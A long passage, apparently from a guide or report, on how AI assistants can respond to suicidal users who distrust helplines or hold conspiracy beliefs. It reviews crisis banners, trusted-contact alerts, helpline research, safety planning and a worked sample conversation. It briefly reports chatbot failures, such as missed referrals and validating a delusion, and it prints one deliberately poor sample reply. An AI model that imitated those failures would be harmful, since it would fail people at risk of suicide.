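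Hateful content can be handled in the same way. If the writer had blamed an ethnic group for rigging the world, the assistant could say that it disagrees, which needs only one sentence, and then ask about the wish to die. It shouldn't wait for the writer to apologise or behave better before asking. It also shouldn't leave the hatred unchallenged to avoid conflict, since accepting the premise has its own dangers.

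Partial refusal does least to address the fear of a bad answer, because it specifies what a model should leave out but not what it should say. Goel and colleagues found that when models saw the post alone, the main source of risk was inattention to what the person had disclosed. For a small model with no instructions, running in an app that nobody monitors, a brief refusal that names a source of help might do less harm than the reply the model would otherwise give. The checklist doesn't measure how much harm each kind of reply does, so it can't settle that question. But the developer of such an app has a less drastic remedy than refusing, since the clinicians' instructions reduced risky replies in small models as well as large ones.

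## Redirecting the person to helplines and other people

An AI assistant cannot sit with someone overnight, drive them to a hospital or knock on their door the next morning, so developers train assistants to point suicidal users towards people who can. Getting someone to use a helpline number is harder than giving it to them, especially if they have turned it down in advance, as the writer of the example message did.

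### Numbers, banners and buttons

The simplest redirection is a phone number in the assistant's reply. This works in any app, but the model has to choose the right service for the person's country, and models sometimes recommend irrelevant or unreliable services.

A banner, like the one Anthropic's classifier triggers in Claude's app, avoids that problem because the company decides what it contains. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner without affecting their account. It then does not reappear for about two hours. If someone dismisses it after a gloomy joke and admits to a plan an hour later, any referral has to come from Claude's reply.

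The helplines in the banner come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified crisis services in more than 170 countries. The app selects from it by the user's location. The banner can also offer a safety-planning tool made by Koko, a non-profit. Anthropic sends neither Koko nor the helplines anything about the user's conversations. This protects privacy, but the user must explain everything again to a stranger.

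A button can at least save the person from dialling a helpline. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, a review based on test accounts that posed as teenagers, found that users could call or text 988 without leaving the app. The reviewers also liked how firmly Claude kept recommending help, and that it made clear it would not keep engaging with a tester who described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help. They criticised Claude for asking follow-up questions in mental health conversations instead of quickly handing the person over to real-world care.

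A quick handover makes sense for a teenager with a parent in the next room, but less so for an adult who has just said that the helplines belong to the enemy. If the assistant refuses to keep talking until that adult accepts a referral, they may end up talking to no one.

### Alerting someone the user has chosen

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering a way to involve another person without the user having to call anyone. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may alert in a crisis. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, and either person can end the arrangement at any time.

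If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to contact that person themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case and aims to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details or transcript of the chat.

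These rules avoid the worst faults of Samaritans Radar, which alerted people the person at risk had not chosen and did not know about. But they also mean the feature does nothing for anyone who has not set it up.

As of September 2026, many users probably had not heard of ChatGPT's feature for alerting contacts when a user is in crisis. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Outsiders can't judge whether the feature helps without those numbers or any data on what contacts do after an alert.

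Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had been suicidal, and they wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's nudge would persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Such people often believe they are a burden, and they may see a feature that alerts a friend as another way to burden that friend.

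The writer of the example message would instead object to letting a technology company's staff review their conversation, which the feature requires. They might still agree if they had chosen their brother as the contact months earlier and knew exactly what he would receive.

### Whether helplines help

The best-known studies of American crisis lines are by Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and her colleagues. In 2003 and 2004, they assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight crisis centres at the start and end of their calls, and found that callers became less suicidal during the call. They reached 380 of the callers again over the next few weeks, and the hopelessness and psychological pain of this group had continued to fall.

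That study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better anyway. The callers the researchers could not reach may have done worse. A later study included 550 people whom counsellors from the national Lifeline, now called 988, had phoned back after a crisis. About 80% said the follow-up had helped to stop them from killing themselves. That is impressive, but it relies on callers' own judgement of what they would have done otherwise.

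Gould's team also gathered stronger evidence in a trial of counsellor training. Seventeen Lifeline centres received a course in suicide intervention at different times, in random order. Researchers listened to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people. Callers were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of calls with trained counsellors. These improvements were linked to a few things counsellors did, including exploring the caller's reasons for living and the friends and relatives they could turn to.

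This trial compared trained counsellors with untrained ones, so it shows that what a counsellor does on the phone matters, but not how callers would have fared without a helpline. Researchers could not ethically turn suicidal callers away to find out. The evidence therefore supports offering a helpline to someone who might use it, though the effect on deaths is unknown.

### How few people follow a referral

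Even people who have found a helpline's website may not go on to contact it. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website, which about 3,800 people complete each month. Around 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024).

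One way to get more people to use crisis services is to ask what is stopping them and respond to it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) is the main test of this approach. The trial took place on an app run by the company Koko, where users at the time helped one another with stressful problems. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them received a list of crisis services. They had already been randomly assigned, 805 to use the app as usual and 775 to receive this additional help.

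The app asked people in the second group, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% said "very likely". The others saw a menu of common objections and could tap on any of them to read a short answer, which acknowledged the concern before correcting misconceptions. Their most common reasons were:

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of reluctant users |
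|---|---|
| Just wanted to chat | 53.1% |
| Did not want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts were too intense | 30.7% |
| Did not trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and 41.3% replied. Among them, 48.9% of the second group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the first. If none of the others used a service, the figures drop to 20.5% and 16.1%, which would mean one extra person reaching a crisis service for about every 23 who received the intervention. That is a worthwhile gain from a few automated sentences, although the results are self-reported and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

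Jaroszewski and colleagues also found that 43.3% of the people who had said they were unlikely to use a service, and who answered the follow-up, reported using one. The trial cannot show how many of them the answers persuaded, because the researchers did not ask the first group how likely they were to use a service.

Van der Burgt tried a similar approach on the Dutch website, with disappointing results. The trial included 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts, none of whom had said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. A randomly assigned half then read a message that addressed that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, and the rest read general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message clicked through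 to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice, a difference well within chance. Those who read the tailored message said they were slightly more likely to call later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did.

The two results may be compatible. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was stopping them, but on Koko only the second group did. If answering that question produces most of the benefit, the Dutch trial would find no difference between its groups even though the approach helps. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that asking people how likely they were to use a service could have influenced them. They also found no link between the objections people read about and whether those people later used a service.

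About a third of each Dutch group clicked through, whereas fewer than one in ten ordinary test-takers visit the contact page. People who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help. But the trial also ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and offering this choice at the right moment may work better than a persuasive paragraph. Another trial could test this by giving some people the buttons without the question.

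### When the helpline looks like part of the system

The Koko figures suggest that distrust of crisis services is common among people in crisis, most of whom are presumably not conspiracy theorists. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. Someone who says of crisis services "They're part of it" may therefore be expressing an ordinary fear in dramatic terms, and an assistant can address that fear with facts.

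A crisis line connects the caller with a trained person, who may be a volunteer, a professional counsellor or someone who has been through a similar crisis. That person listens, asks about suicide, helps the caller plan how to stay safe and may suggest longer-term support. Callers do not have to give their name. Anthropic tells users that helplines generally keep calls confidential unless the responder believes someone's safety is at immediate and serious risk. Even then, it says, helplines usually try to work with the caller first. Policies differ, so it suggests asking the helpline about its own.

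Helplines send emergency services in rare cases, which matters to someone who fears the police. Koko told its users that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases, while 988 has put the figure at under 2%. The risk is higher for a person in immediate danger, because those are the cases in which helplines intervene. An assistant should therefore never promise that "they will never send anyone".

Facts will not help much if the person believes that the counsellor is personally out to get them. An assistant can then look for someone who is outside the supposed plot. There are several possibilities:

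- **A friend or relative.** This is often the best choice, because the person already trusts them and they can physically be there. The assistant should let the person choose, since a relative may be abusive or may figure in a delusion.
- **A clinician they know.** Someone who distrusts psychiatry may still trust the family doctor who has treated them for ten years.
- **A peer line.** People who have had mental health problems of their own run "warmlines" for callers who want to talk but are not in immediate danger. Some peer services, such as Trans Lifeline in the United States, do not call emergency services without the caller's consent.
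- **Former members of extremist groups.** They know the beliefs from the inside, so they are harder to dismiss as naive outsiders.

Facebook tested the last idea in 2019. Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme* describes how, when users in the United States or Australia searched for white supremacist or neo-Nazi material, Facebook offered them a link to an organisation that helps people leave extremist groups. The Australian partner was EXIT Australia. Its founder, Matthew Quinn, a former white supremacist gang leader, said in The Sydney Morning Herald's *Former extremist teams up with Facebook* (2019) that he wanted to help people "who are stuck in it like I was". These organisations are not crisis services, however, and someone who may attempt suicide tonight needs help sooner than a volunteer can arrange a meeting.

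Former extremists are also a poor match for members of nihilistic groups such as 764, where ideology plays little part. Sivignon (2026) argues in *Escape The Void* that programmes designed to change ideology do not suit these groups, and that members who want to leave need specialised support that takes account of trauma, because many face blackmail and coercion.

### Advertising help to people who search for extremist material

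The Redirect Method, an advertising program, is the closest real-world test of redirecting people with hostile or conspiratorial beliefs. Moonshot, a company that works against violent extremism, developed it with Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google. When someone searches for extremist material, the program shows an advertisement alongside the results. These advertisements originally linked to videos that challenged the ideology.

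In 2017, Moonshot also tried advertising mental health support. Axios' *‘Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reports that people searching for extremist material were 48% more likely than a comparison group to click on these advertisements, and those searching for the most violent content were 115% more likely. The National gives separate figures for far-right audiences (48%) and Islamist audiences (47%).

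The press reports omit how often the comparison group clicked, so the increases may be smaller than they sound. If 2% of that group clicked, a 48% increase would bring the rate to about 3%. The people who clicked might also have been suicidal, lonely, curious or researching extremism, and the experiment did not track whether they got help.

Moonshot's *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* describes a Canadian pilot that advertised for six months to people who searched for or watched incel and violent far-right material in 2021 and 2022. The advertisements offered confidential support from teams that included therapists, youth workers and a psychiatrist.

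| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Times the advertisements reached users | 44,508 |
| Visits to a support team's website | 786 |
| People who contacted a counsellor | 22 |
| People who registered and stayed for several months | 4 |

Only about one visitor in 36 made contact, but the pilot barely burdened those who ignored it, and the counsellors found real needs among those who got in touch. Loneliness was the most common grievance, and several conversations showed signs of conspiratorial thinking. Moonshot reports that at least one person who initially described violent impulses later found more hopeful alternatives. However, the company evaluated its own programme, and without a comparison group it cannot show that the service caused the change.

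The pilot offers some clues about how to word a referral. Viewers of incel content clicked on advertisements about isolation at twice the rate of those on other themes, although the difference was not statistically significant. On YouTube, people were most likely to watch advertisements that addressed a feeling of being under attack. One of the support teams thought that clients had opened up because it offered a "non-judgmental discussion space" and was plainly "not an equivalent of 911". The Koko users who "just want to chat" might have felt the same. The writer of the example message may accept an offer of a person to talk to more readily than an offer of crisis intervention, even if the same person would answer the phone.

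Nearly two-thirds of the people who made contact did so outside working hours, when many local services are closed. One team warned that it could not have coped if all 15 of its clients had written on the same day. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could easily overwhelm a small specialist service by recommending it.

Research on similar campaigns has not shown that they change anyone's mind. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated an earlier version of the Redirect Method. People clicked on its ads about as often as on most advertisements, but RAND could not show any effect on their beliefs or behaviour, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019). *Public Mental Health Approaches to Online Radicalisation* (2023), a systematic review, looked for evidence on mental health approaches for people who engage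 with radical content online, but excluded every paper it retrieved.

Moonshot ran another campaign around the 2020 US presidential election with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which fights antisemitism. People who searched for phrases about killing a particular senator saw a video of a news presenter encouraging viewers to look after their mental health. Across the whole campaign, people watched the recommended videos for more than 33 hours over more than 34,000 searches, or about three and a half seconds per search (ADL, 2021). The researchers also noticed that QAnon followers began to talk openly about suicidal thoughts after the election, when "Q", the conspiracy theory's anonymous source, had gone quiet. Losing the belief may have endangered them as much as holding it, so redirecting a suicidal believer to material that debunks a conspiracy theory could leave them worse off.

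An assistant has a major advantage over an advertisement because the person is already talking to it. It can find out what they fear and whom they trust before it suggests anyone to contact.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to helplines. It defines these chatbots as systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. It is debatable whether general assistants count, since many people use them for both work and companionship.

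A company that runs a companion chatbot must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish details of the protocol online. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices they have issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

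New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It requires AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, which could interrupt the sort of very long conversation that the Belgian man had with Eliza.

These laws set a sensible minimum, since Eliza gave him no referral. But California will count a notice that drives someone away the same as one that leads to a call. A company worried about lawsuits has a strong reason to display a helpline number at the slightest mention of death, but little reason to find out whether anyone uses it. A more useful report would include how many users opened a helpline chat or pressed the call button, which companies could count without identifying them.

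### Redirecting the example message

A bad redirection of the example message might read:

> "I hear that you don't trust hotlines, but they are completely confidential and only want to help. Please call 988 right now, or go to your nearest emergency room."

The first sentence mentions the person's objection only to overrule it, and "completely confidential" is false. The second offers what they refused, then a hospital, which they may fear even more. The assistant doesn't ask whether they are in danger tonight or why they distrust hotlines, so it can't find a better option. Replying "You're right, you can't trust them" would be the opposite mistake. It might win the person's confidence but would discourage them from using a service they may need later.

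Before redirecting the writer anywhere, the assistant needs to ask directly about suicide. Suppose it has done so, and the writer has replied that they think about it but would not do anything tonight. It could continue:

> "Thank you for telling me. I won't keep pushing hotlines. The app may still show a crisis number because you mentioned suicide. What worries you most about calling one? Is there anyone you still trust enough to tell how bad things have got?"

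The sentence about the app warns the person that a hotline banner may appear. Without that warning, a banner that appears just as the assistant promises not to push a hotline could seem like a trick. The assistant can only give the warning if the developer tells the model that the app has such a banner. The banner would probably also satisfy California's law, so the reply could do something more useful.

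If the writer says they are afraid of the police, the assistant can explain that most calls end without the helpline sending anyone, that staff may send someone if they believe a life is in immediate danger, and that the writer can ask about the policy before saying anything else. If the writer mentions a sister, the assistant can help them write her a text, which doesn't need to mention the collapse: "I'm having a rough time and I don't want to be on my own with it. Can you call me tonight?"

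If the writer had said they might act tonight, the assistant would need to bring up emergency help despite their objection. It should do so openly: "I know you asked me not to, but I'm worried you could die tonight, and I think someone needs to be with you." It can then give the emergency and helpline numbers and ask who could reach them fastest.

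## Staying in the conversation and offering support

Someone who has turned down a helpline may still be willing to keep talking to the assistant, and engaged support uses that willingness. Its steps come from crisis lines and hospital emergency departments, where researchers have tested some of them well, but almost nobody has tested them when a chatbot delivers them.

### Answering the wish to die first

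The assistant should respond to "I'd rather be gone" before anything else in the example message, because a suicidal crisis may be urgent and they can discuss the collapse later. Starting with the rigged system also suggests that the writer's politics matter more than their life.

The worldview can still come into the conversation. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* describes a new approach for British emergency departments, in which the practitioner first invites the patient to tell the story of what led to the crisis. Many people will bring up what they think is wrong with the world as part of what has happened to them. In a chat, the assistant could ask, "What's been going on that makes you feel you'd rather be gone?"

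This approach followed a review of brief interventions for suicidal patients. The effective ones combined a good working relationship, information, safety planning and later follow-up. An assistant can attempt the first three but is badly placed to follow up later.

### Asking directly about suicide

Many people fear that asking about suicide will plant the idea. Professionals often share the fear, according to research cited in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, and some hold back because they don't know how to ask or what to say next.

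Three reviews have looked for this harm and not found it. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 studies and found no significant ill effects. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies and found a small fall in suicidal ideation (standardised difference −0.13), which was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The questions may not have caused all of that fall, because distressed people often feel a little better by the time researchers measure them again.

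Studies that compare people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't are more convincing. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight such studies and found no significant difference in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress. They still want more good trials before anyone rules out harm completely. So an assistant's main reason to ask is to find out whether the person is thinking about suicide, and any relief the question brings is an added benefit.

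Asking about suicidal thoughts repeatedly may have different effects from asking once. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* examines what people at high risk said about answering repeated questionnaires on their suicidal thoughts in daily life. Some reported that the questions intensified or triggered those thoughts, usually for a few hours, while others noticed no effect. Nobody reported any effect on planning or behaviour. An assistant that asks the same question after every message would be doing something similar without the researchers' safeguards. It makes more sense to ask once, clearly, and again if something changes.

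The wording of the question also matters. "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" is hard to misunderstand, while "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" pushes the person towards saying no.

Chatbots often don't ask whether the user is suicidal. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The chatbot had missed the signs of risk in 1.5% of the clinicians' ratings, but in 53.3% it had failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. This is another version of the recognition-intervention gap, in conversations with no delusion that could explain it.

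### Acknowledging the feeling without the belief

Non-collusive empathy comes from clinical guidance on psychosis, which also advises clinicians to steer the patient towards coping, safety and professional help. Aquilina and colleagues cite interviews with psychiatrists in acute care. These psychiatrists ask patients what they believe and how it affects them, but they are cautious about questioning whether the beliefs are true, because a patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop trusting them.

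An assistant trying to comfort a user can accidentally endorse a conspiracy theory with a single verb. "It must be frightening to know that they're all in on it" sounds kind, but "know" implies that the plot is real, as would "realise" or "notice". "It must be frightening to feel that nobody is on your side" is just as warm and leaves open whether there is a plot.

An assistant can also mislead a user by not saying whether it shares their belief. A user who asks three times whether the assistant agrees that everything is rigged, and gets only sympathy each time, may reasonably conclude that it does. When someone asks directly, the assistant can answer honestly in a few words, such as "I don't see it that way, but I can hear how trapped you feel."

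### How soon, and what is within reach

If the person says they are thinking of suicide, the assistant needs to know how close they are to acting. Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions that gives them a common language for severity. Saltz and Leibowicz describe its range as a wish to be dead, then active thoughts, planning and intent, and finally preparation and an attempt. The assistant can follow roughly the same order, asking whether the person has thought about how they would do it, has a time in mind, and has done anything to prepare.

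The assistant doesn't need details of the method, but it is useful to know whether something dangerous is close by. It can ask, "Is there anything near you that you've thought of using? You don't have to tell me what it is." This judgement applies to text conversations with an AI. A clinician in the room would usually ask for more detail and could do more with the answer.

The next step is to put distance between the person and anything they might use to harm themselves. Clinicians call this means restriction, and Saltz and Leibowicz count it among the approaches with good evidence. It works because crises pass, so making it slower or harder to act gives the most intense period time to end. Someone else might keep the dangerous item for a while, or the person might go somewhere else.

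People who expect society to break down may object more than most to moving the item, because they may also keep it for protection. Arguing about whether they will need it would turn the conversation back to collapse. The assistant can avoid this by making the request temporary, as in "Could it be somewhere else just for tonight?" The person can agree to that without deciding whether they will need the item later.

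An assistant can't check whether the person has followed a suggestion, but it can ask them to do so now and wait for them to come back. This is better than leaving the suggestion in a list.

### Reasons for living

Clinicians also try to strengthen whatever is keeping the person alive. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that these protective factors are more than the absence of risk. A person can be depressed and recently bereaved and still have close friends or a faith that keeps them from suicide.

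The assistant should ask people for their reasons for living instead of supplying them. "Think of your family" may distress someone who believes that their family would be better off without them. The assistant can ask "What has kept you going until now?" without guessing the reason, because something must have kept the person going if they are still there to answer.

In a conversation about doom, small, immediate reasons to live probably hold up better than grand ones. The writer of the example message has already given up on the future of civilisation, but they may still want to feed the cat or find out how a nephew's exam went. Some people stay alive out of stubbornness, and that is also a good enough reason for tonight.

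### Making a safety plan

A safety plan puts the answers in writing. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* describes the version that the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed as a prioritised list, in the patient's own words, of coping strategies and supports for use before or during a crisis. The writer of the example message might end up with something like this:

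| Part of the plan | What the writer might put |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | Reading collapse forums after midnight |
| Things I can do alone | Shut the laptop, shower, walk the dog |
| People and places that take my mind off it | The late café, Sam's games night |
| People I can ask for help | My sister |
| Professionals and services | My own doctor, a peer line, the emergency number |
| Making my surroundings safer | My neighbour keeps it for now |

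This table doesn't require the writer to change their mind about the system. It even draws on their worldview, because they can recognise late-night reading about collapse as a warning sign without thinking the forums are wrong.

The best-known study of safety planning, published in 2018, covered 1,640 patients who had come to the emergency departments of nine American veterans' hospitals with a suicide-related concern and did not need to be admitted. At five of the hospitals, staff made a safety plan with each patient and phoned at least twice afterwards. Over the next six months, 36 of the 1,186 patients at those hospitals (3.0%) showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of 454 (5.3%) at the four hospitals that gave their usual care. That is about one fewer person showing suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the plan and calls. Patients who received them also had roughly twice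 the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes this as a randomised trial, but the study compared patients at different hospitals without randomly assigning them, so other differences between the hospitals may explain some of the result. Other evidence is consistent with the result. The article reports a pooled relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour in adults (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80), and a trial in eight emergency departments, which did use random assignment, where more screening and safety planning reduced suicides and suicide-related health visits by 43%. The evidence for young people is weaker because the studies are smaller and less rigorous.

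An assistant can't assume these results apply to the safety plans it helps people make. The patients in the 2018 study made their plans with trained staff who later phoned them, and *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* finds that plans seem to work better as part of a wider programme of care than alone. Someone who makes a plan with a chatbot may have nobody to follow up with them. The plan is still worth making, since it takes little effort and the person can show it to a doctor or relative later. They should save a copy outside the chat.

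An assistant should not ask the person to promise not to harm themselves. Clinicians once used "no-suicide contracts", in which patients made this promise. *Safety Planning*, an article about patients leaving psychiatric hospital, reports no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour and warns that patients may hide their thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. "Promise me you won't do anything tonight" would carry the same risk, and it would also ask a suspicious person to make a commitment.

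### Bringing in another person

The assistant can help the user reach one of the people named in the plan. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates about what a useful reply would do at this point. They suggested small steps, such as listing the people in the user's life who might be supportive, practising what to say, or asking where the user could go for support tomorrow. This "bridge" conversation, as Ajmani and colleagues call it, suits someone who wants help but isn't ready to ask a human for it.

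### Whether to argue with the belief

So far the assistant has not challenged the user's worldview, as clinical guidance on delusions recommends. But most conspiracy theories aren't delusions, and there is now good evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of them.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. (This is not the Costello behind the incel survey.) GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, using evidence chosen to address each person's reasons. In two experiments with 2,044 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. The effect was still present two months later, and it appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The researchers corrected their data in September 2026, and the main result held.

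Their follow-up, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), tested why the AI conversations reduced belief by removing one possible cause at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Belief still fell when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. A single tailored message also reduced belief. Only telling the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect. The AI's use of factual argument was also linked to larger drops in belief, while rapport and appeals to empathy were not.

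Other studies have extended the finding. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations averaging about seven minutes in the aftermath of two crisis events, one of them an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The conversations reduced both belief in new conspiracy theories and the broader suspicion of a cover-up. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar result for much older theories.

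These studies strongly suggest that conspiracy believers can respond to evidence. *Just the Facts* also found that believers trusted generative AI about as much as other people did, so the writer of the example message may be more willing to listen to an assistant than to a hotline.

But the studies don't show that an assistant should start debunking when somebody says they want to die. The participants were volunteers filling in an online survey, not people in crisis, and the studies measured how confident they felt about a statement. A 20% drop would take someone from 80 on the 100-point scale to 64, which is still belief. Nobody measured whether people wanted to live more or less after their belief weakened. Doubt might weaken the reason for dying, or it might take away a community and an explanation all at once, as seems to have happened to some QAnon followers after the 2020 election.

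There is a middle course, in which the assistant disputes only the claim that makes death seem necessary. The example message contains a short argument. Everything is rigged, collapse is certain, and therefore it is better to be gone first. The assistant can leave the first two claims mostly alone and question the "therefore". For example:

> "I'm less certain than you are about what's coming. But even if you turned out to be right, it wouldn't mean you have to die first."

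This avoids Gemini's mistake with Lee, the fictional man who believed in a simulation, because the reason for staying alive holds whether or not the collapse comes. It also resembles what skilled therapists do. In an example from Saltz and Leibowicz, a patient feels like a burden, and the therapist invites the patient to look at the evidence for that together. The therapist challenges the thought closest to suicide and leaves the patient's other opinions for later.

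The middle course requires the assistant to challenge a belief more directly when the belief itself demands a death. If a user says that God has ordered them to die, no part of that belief is safe to leave unchallenged, so the assistant should say plainly that it doesn't believe this and is worried about them. With a conspiracy theory, it can usually say much less. A full debate about the theory could follow on another day, if the person wants one and is safe. No study has compared the middle course with full debunking or with saying nothing about the belief, so the case for it is inferred from the two bodies of research.

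### When the grievance is real or the pessimism is philosophical

"It's all rigged" may be an exaggeration of something true. For example, an office may have stopped the person's disability payments by mistake and ignored two appeals. The assistant should agree with what the facts support and no more. It could say, "If they stopped your money and wouldn't tell you why, you've got good reason to be angry." Replying "You're right, the whole system is against you" would generalize from one office's failure and imply that a third appeal couldn't succeed.

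Real grievances also call for practical help. Saltz and Leibowicz list legal problems and other stressful events among the risk factors for suicide, and an assistant is good at explaining deadlines and drafting letters. It should ask about suicide first and return to the practical problem once it knows the person is safe for now. Fixing that problem may then help them more than further sympathy.

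Reasoned pessimism is harder to handle. If the assistant tells a user who has read Schopenhauer that things will get better, the user will probably conclude that it hasn't understood the question. A more honest reply keeps Schopenhauer's own distinction between a dark view of life and a reason to die. The assistant can discuss the dark view for as long as the user likes, but it should still ask whether the user is talking about their own death, perhaps by saying, "I'm happy to talk about this as philosophy. Is it also about you?"

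If the user says no, the assistant should accept the answer and continue the conversation, while staying alert to signs that the subject has become personal. If they say yes, the assistant should set the philosophy aside for now. A clever debate can let both sides avoid the subject, and the lawsuit over the 15-year-old boy alleges that months of such debate harmed him.

### The example message, reply by reply

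Suppose the writer of the example message is an adult who lives alone and has a sister they rarely speak to. The assistant's first reply is short: "You sound worn out. When you say you'd rather be gone, are you thinking of killing yourself? I heard what you said about hotlines, and I'd like to understand what's going on." The assistant asks about suicide early so that the question doesn't get lost among other topics. It also acknowledges the last sentence of the message without agreeing that hotlines are part of a plot.

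The writer says yes, most nights, and adds that anyone who can see how rigged things are would feel the same. The assistant replies, "Thank you for being straight with me. I don't see all of it the way you do, but I can tell you've felt cornered for a long time. Is tonight different from other nights? Have you thought about when, or how?" The assistant disagrees in half a sentence and offers no evidence, because this isn't the time for a debate. It uses most of the reply to try to learn how soon the writer might act.

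The writer has not set a date but has thought of using something in the flat. The assistant asks for one action and waits: "You don't need to tell me what it is. Could your neighbour hold on to it tonight, or could you put it somewhere that's hard to get at? I'll be here when you've done it." If the writer refused, or said that they meant to act tonight, the assistant would have to bring up emergency help instead.

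The writer comes back and says that the neighbour has it, but that it hardly matters when everything will be over within a year. The assistant then uses the middle course and says, "I'm not as sure as you are about that. Even if you were right, you wouldn't have to die first. What's got you through the nights so far?"

When the writer gives a reason for living by saying, "The dog, I suppose," it would be better for the assistant to reply only, "Tell me about the dog," than to give a speech about how much the dog needs them. The reason came from the writer, so they should be the one to describe it. A plain reply also gives them a rest after four replies full of questions about danger.

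A few messages later the user is calmer, and the assistant suggests a plan. "Could we write down what to do if it gets this bad again? What's usually the first sign?" It asks about one part at a time and writes down the answers in the user's own words. When they reach the part about services, it says, "I'd like to put a crisis line here as a last resort. You can cross it out if you want." The user keeps control of the plan, and the number is there if they change their mind.

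When the sister comes up as someone to ask for help, the assistant can ask, "Would you text her tonight? It doesn't have to be about any of this. I can help you with the first line." Someone who knows the user can do things the assistant can't, such as visiting the next day, and drafting the message together removes one reason not to send it.

Finally, the writer says they are going to bed, and the assistant replies, "I'm glad you told me. I'd like you to copy the plan somewhere outside this chat, because I can't check on you. If you wake up and it's worse, I'd like you to ring your sister or the emergency number before you come back here." The assistant is honest about its limits and doesn't promise that it will always be there. Such a promise would be comforting, but it would also teach the writer to come to the assistant first.

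The writer in this example is unusually cooperative. A real one might demand several more times that the assistant admit everything is rigged, or stop replying after the first question. The assistant should adapt the order of the steps to the writer's responses, but always ask about suicide and immediate danger early.

### OpenAI's sample reply

OpenAI's published reply to the user who believes that aircraft are targeting them is the most detailed example from any large developer of engaged support for someone with a delusion. Much of it is good. It takes the fear seriously, never mocks the user, and asks whether they would feel okay talking to someone instead of ordering them to. It also acknowledges that what they see in the sky may still feel unexplained.

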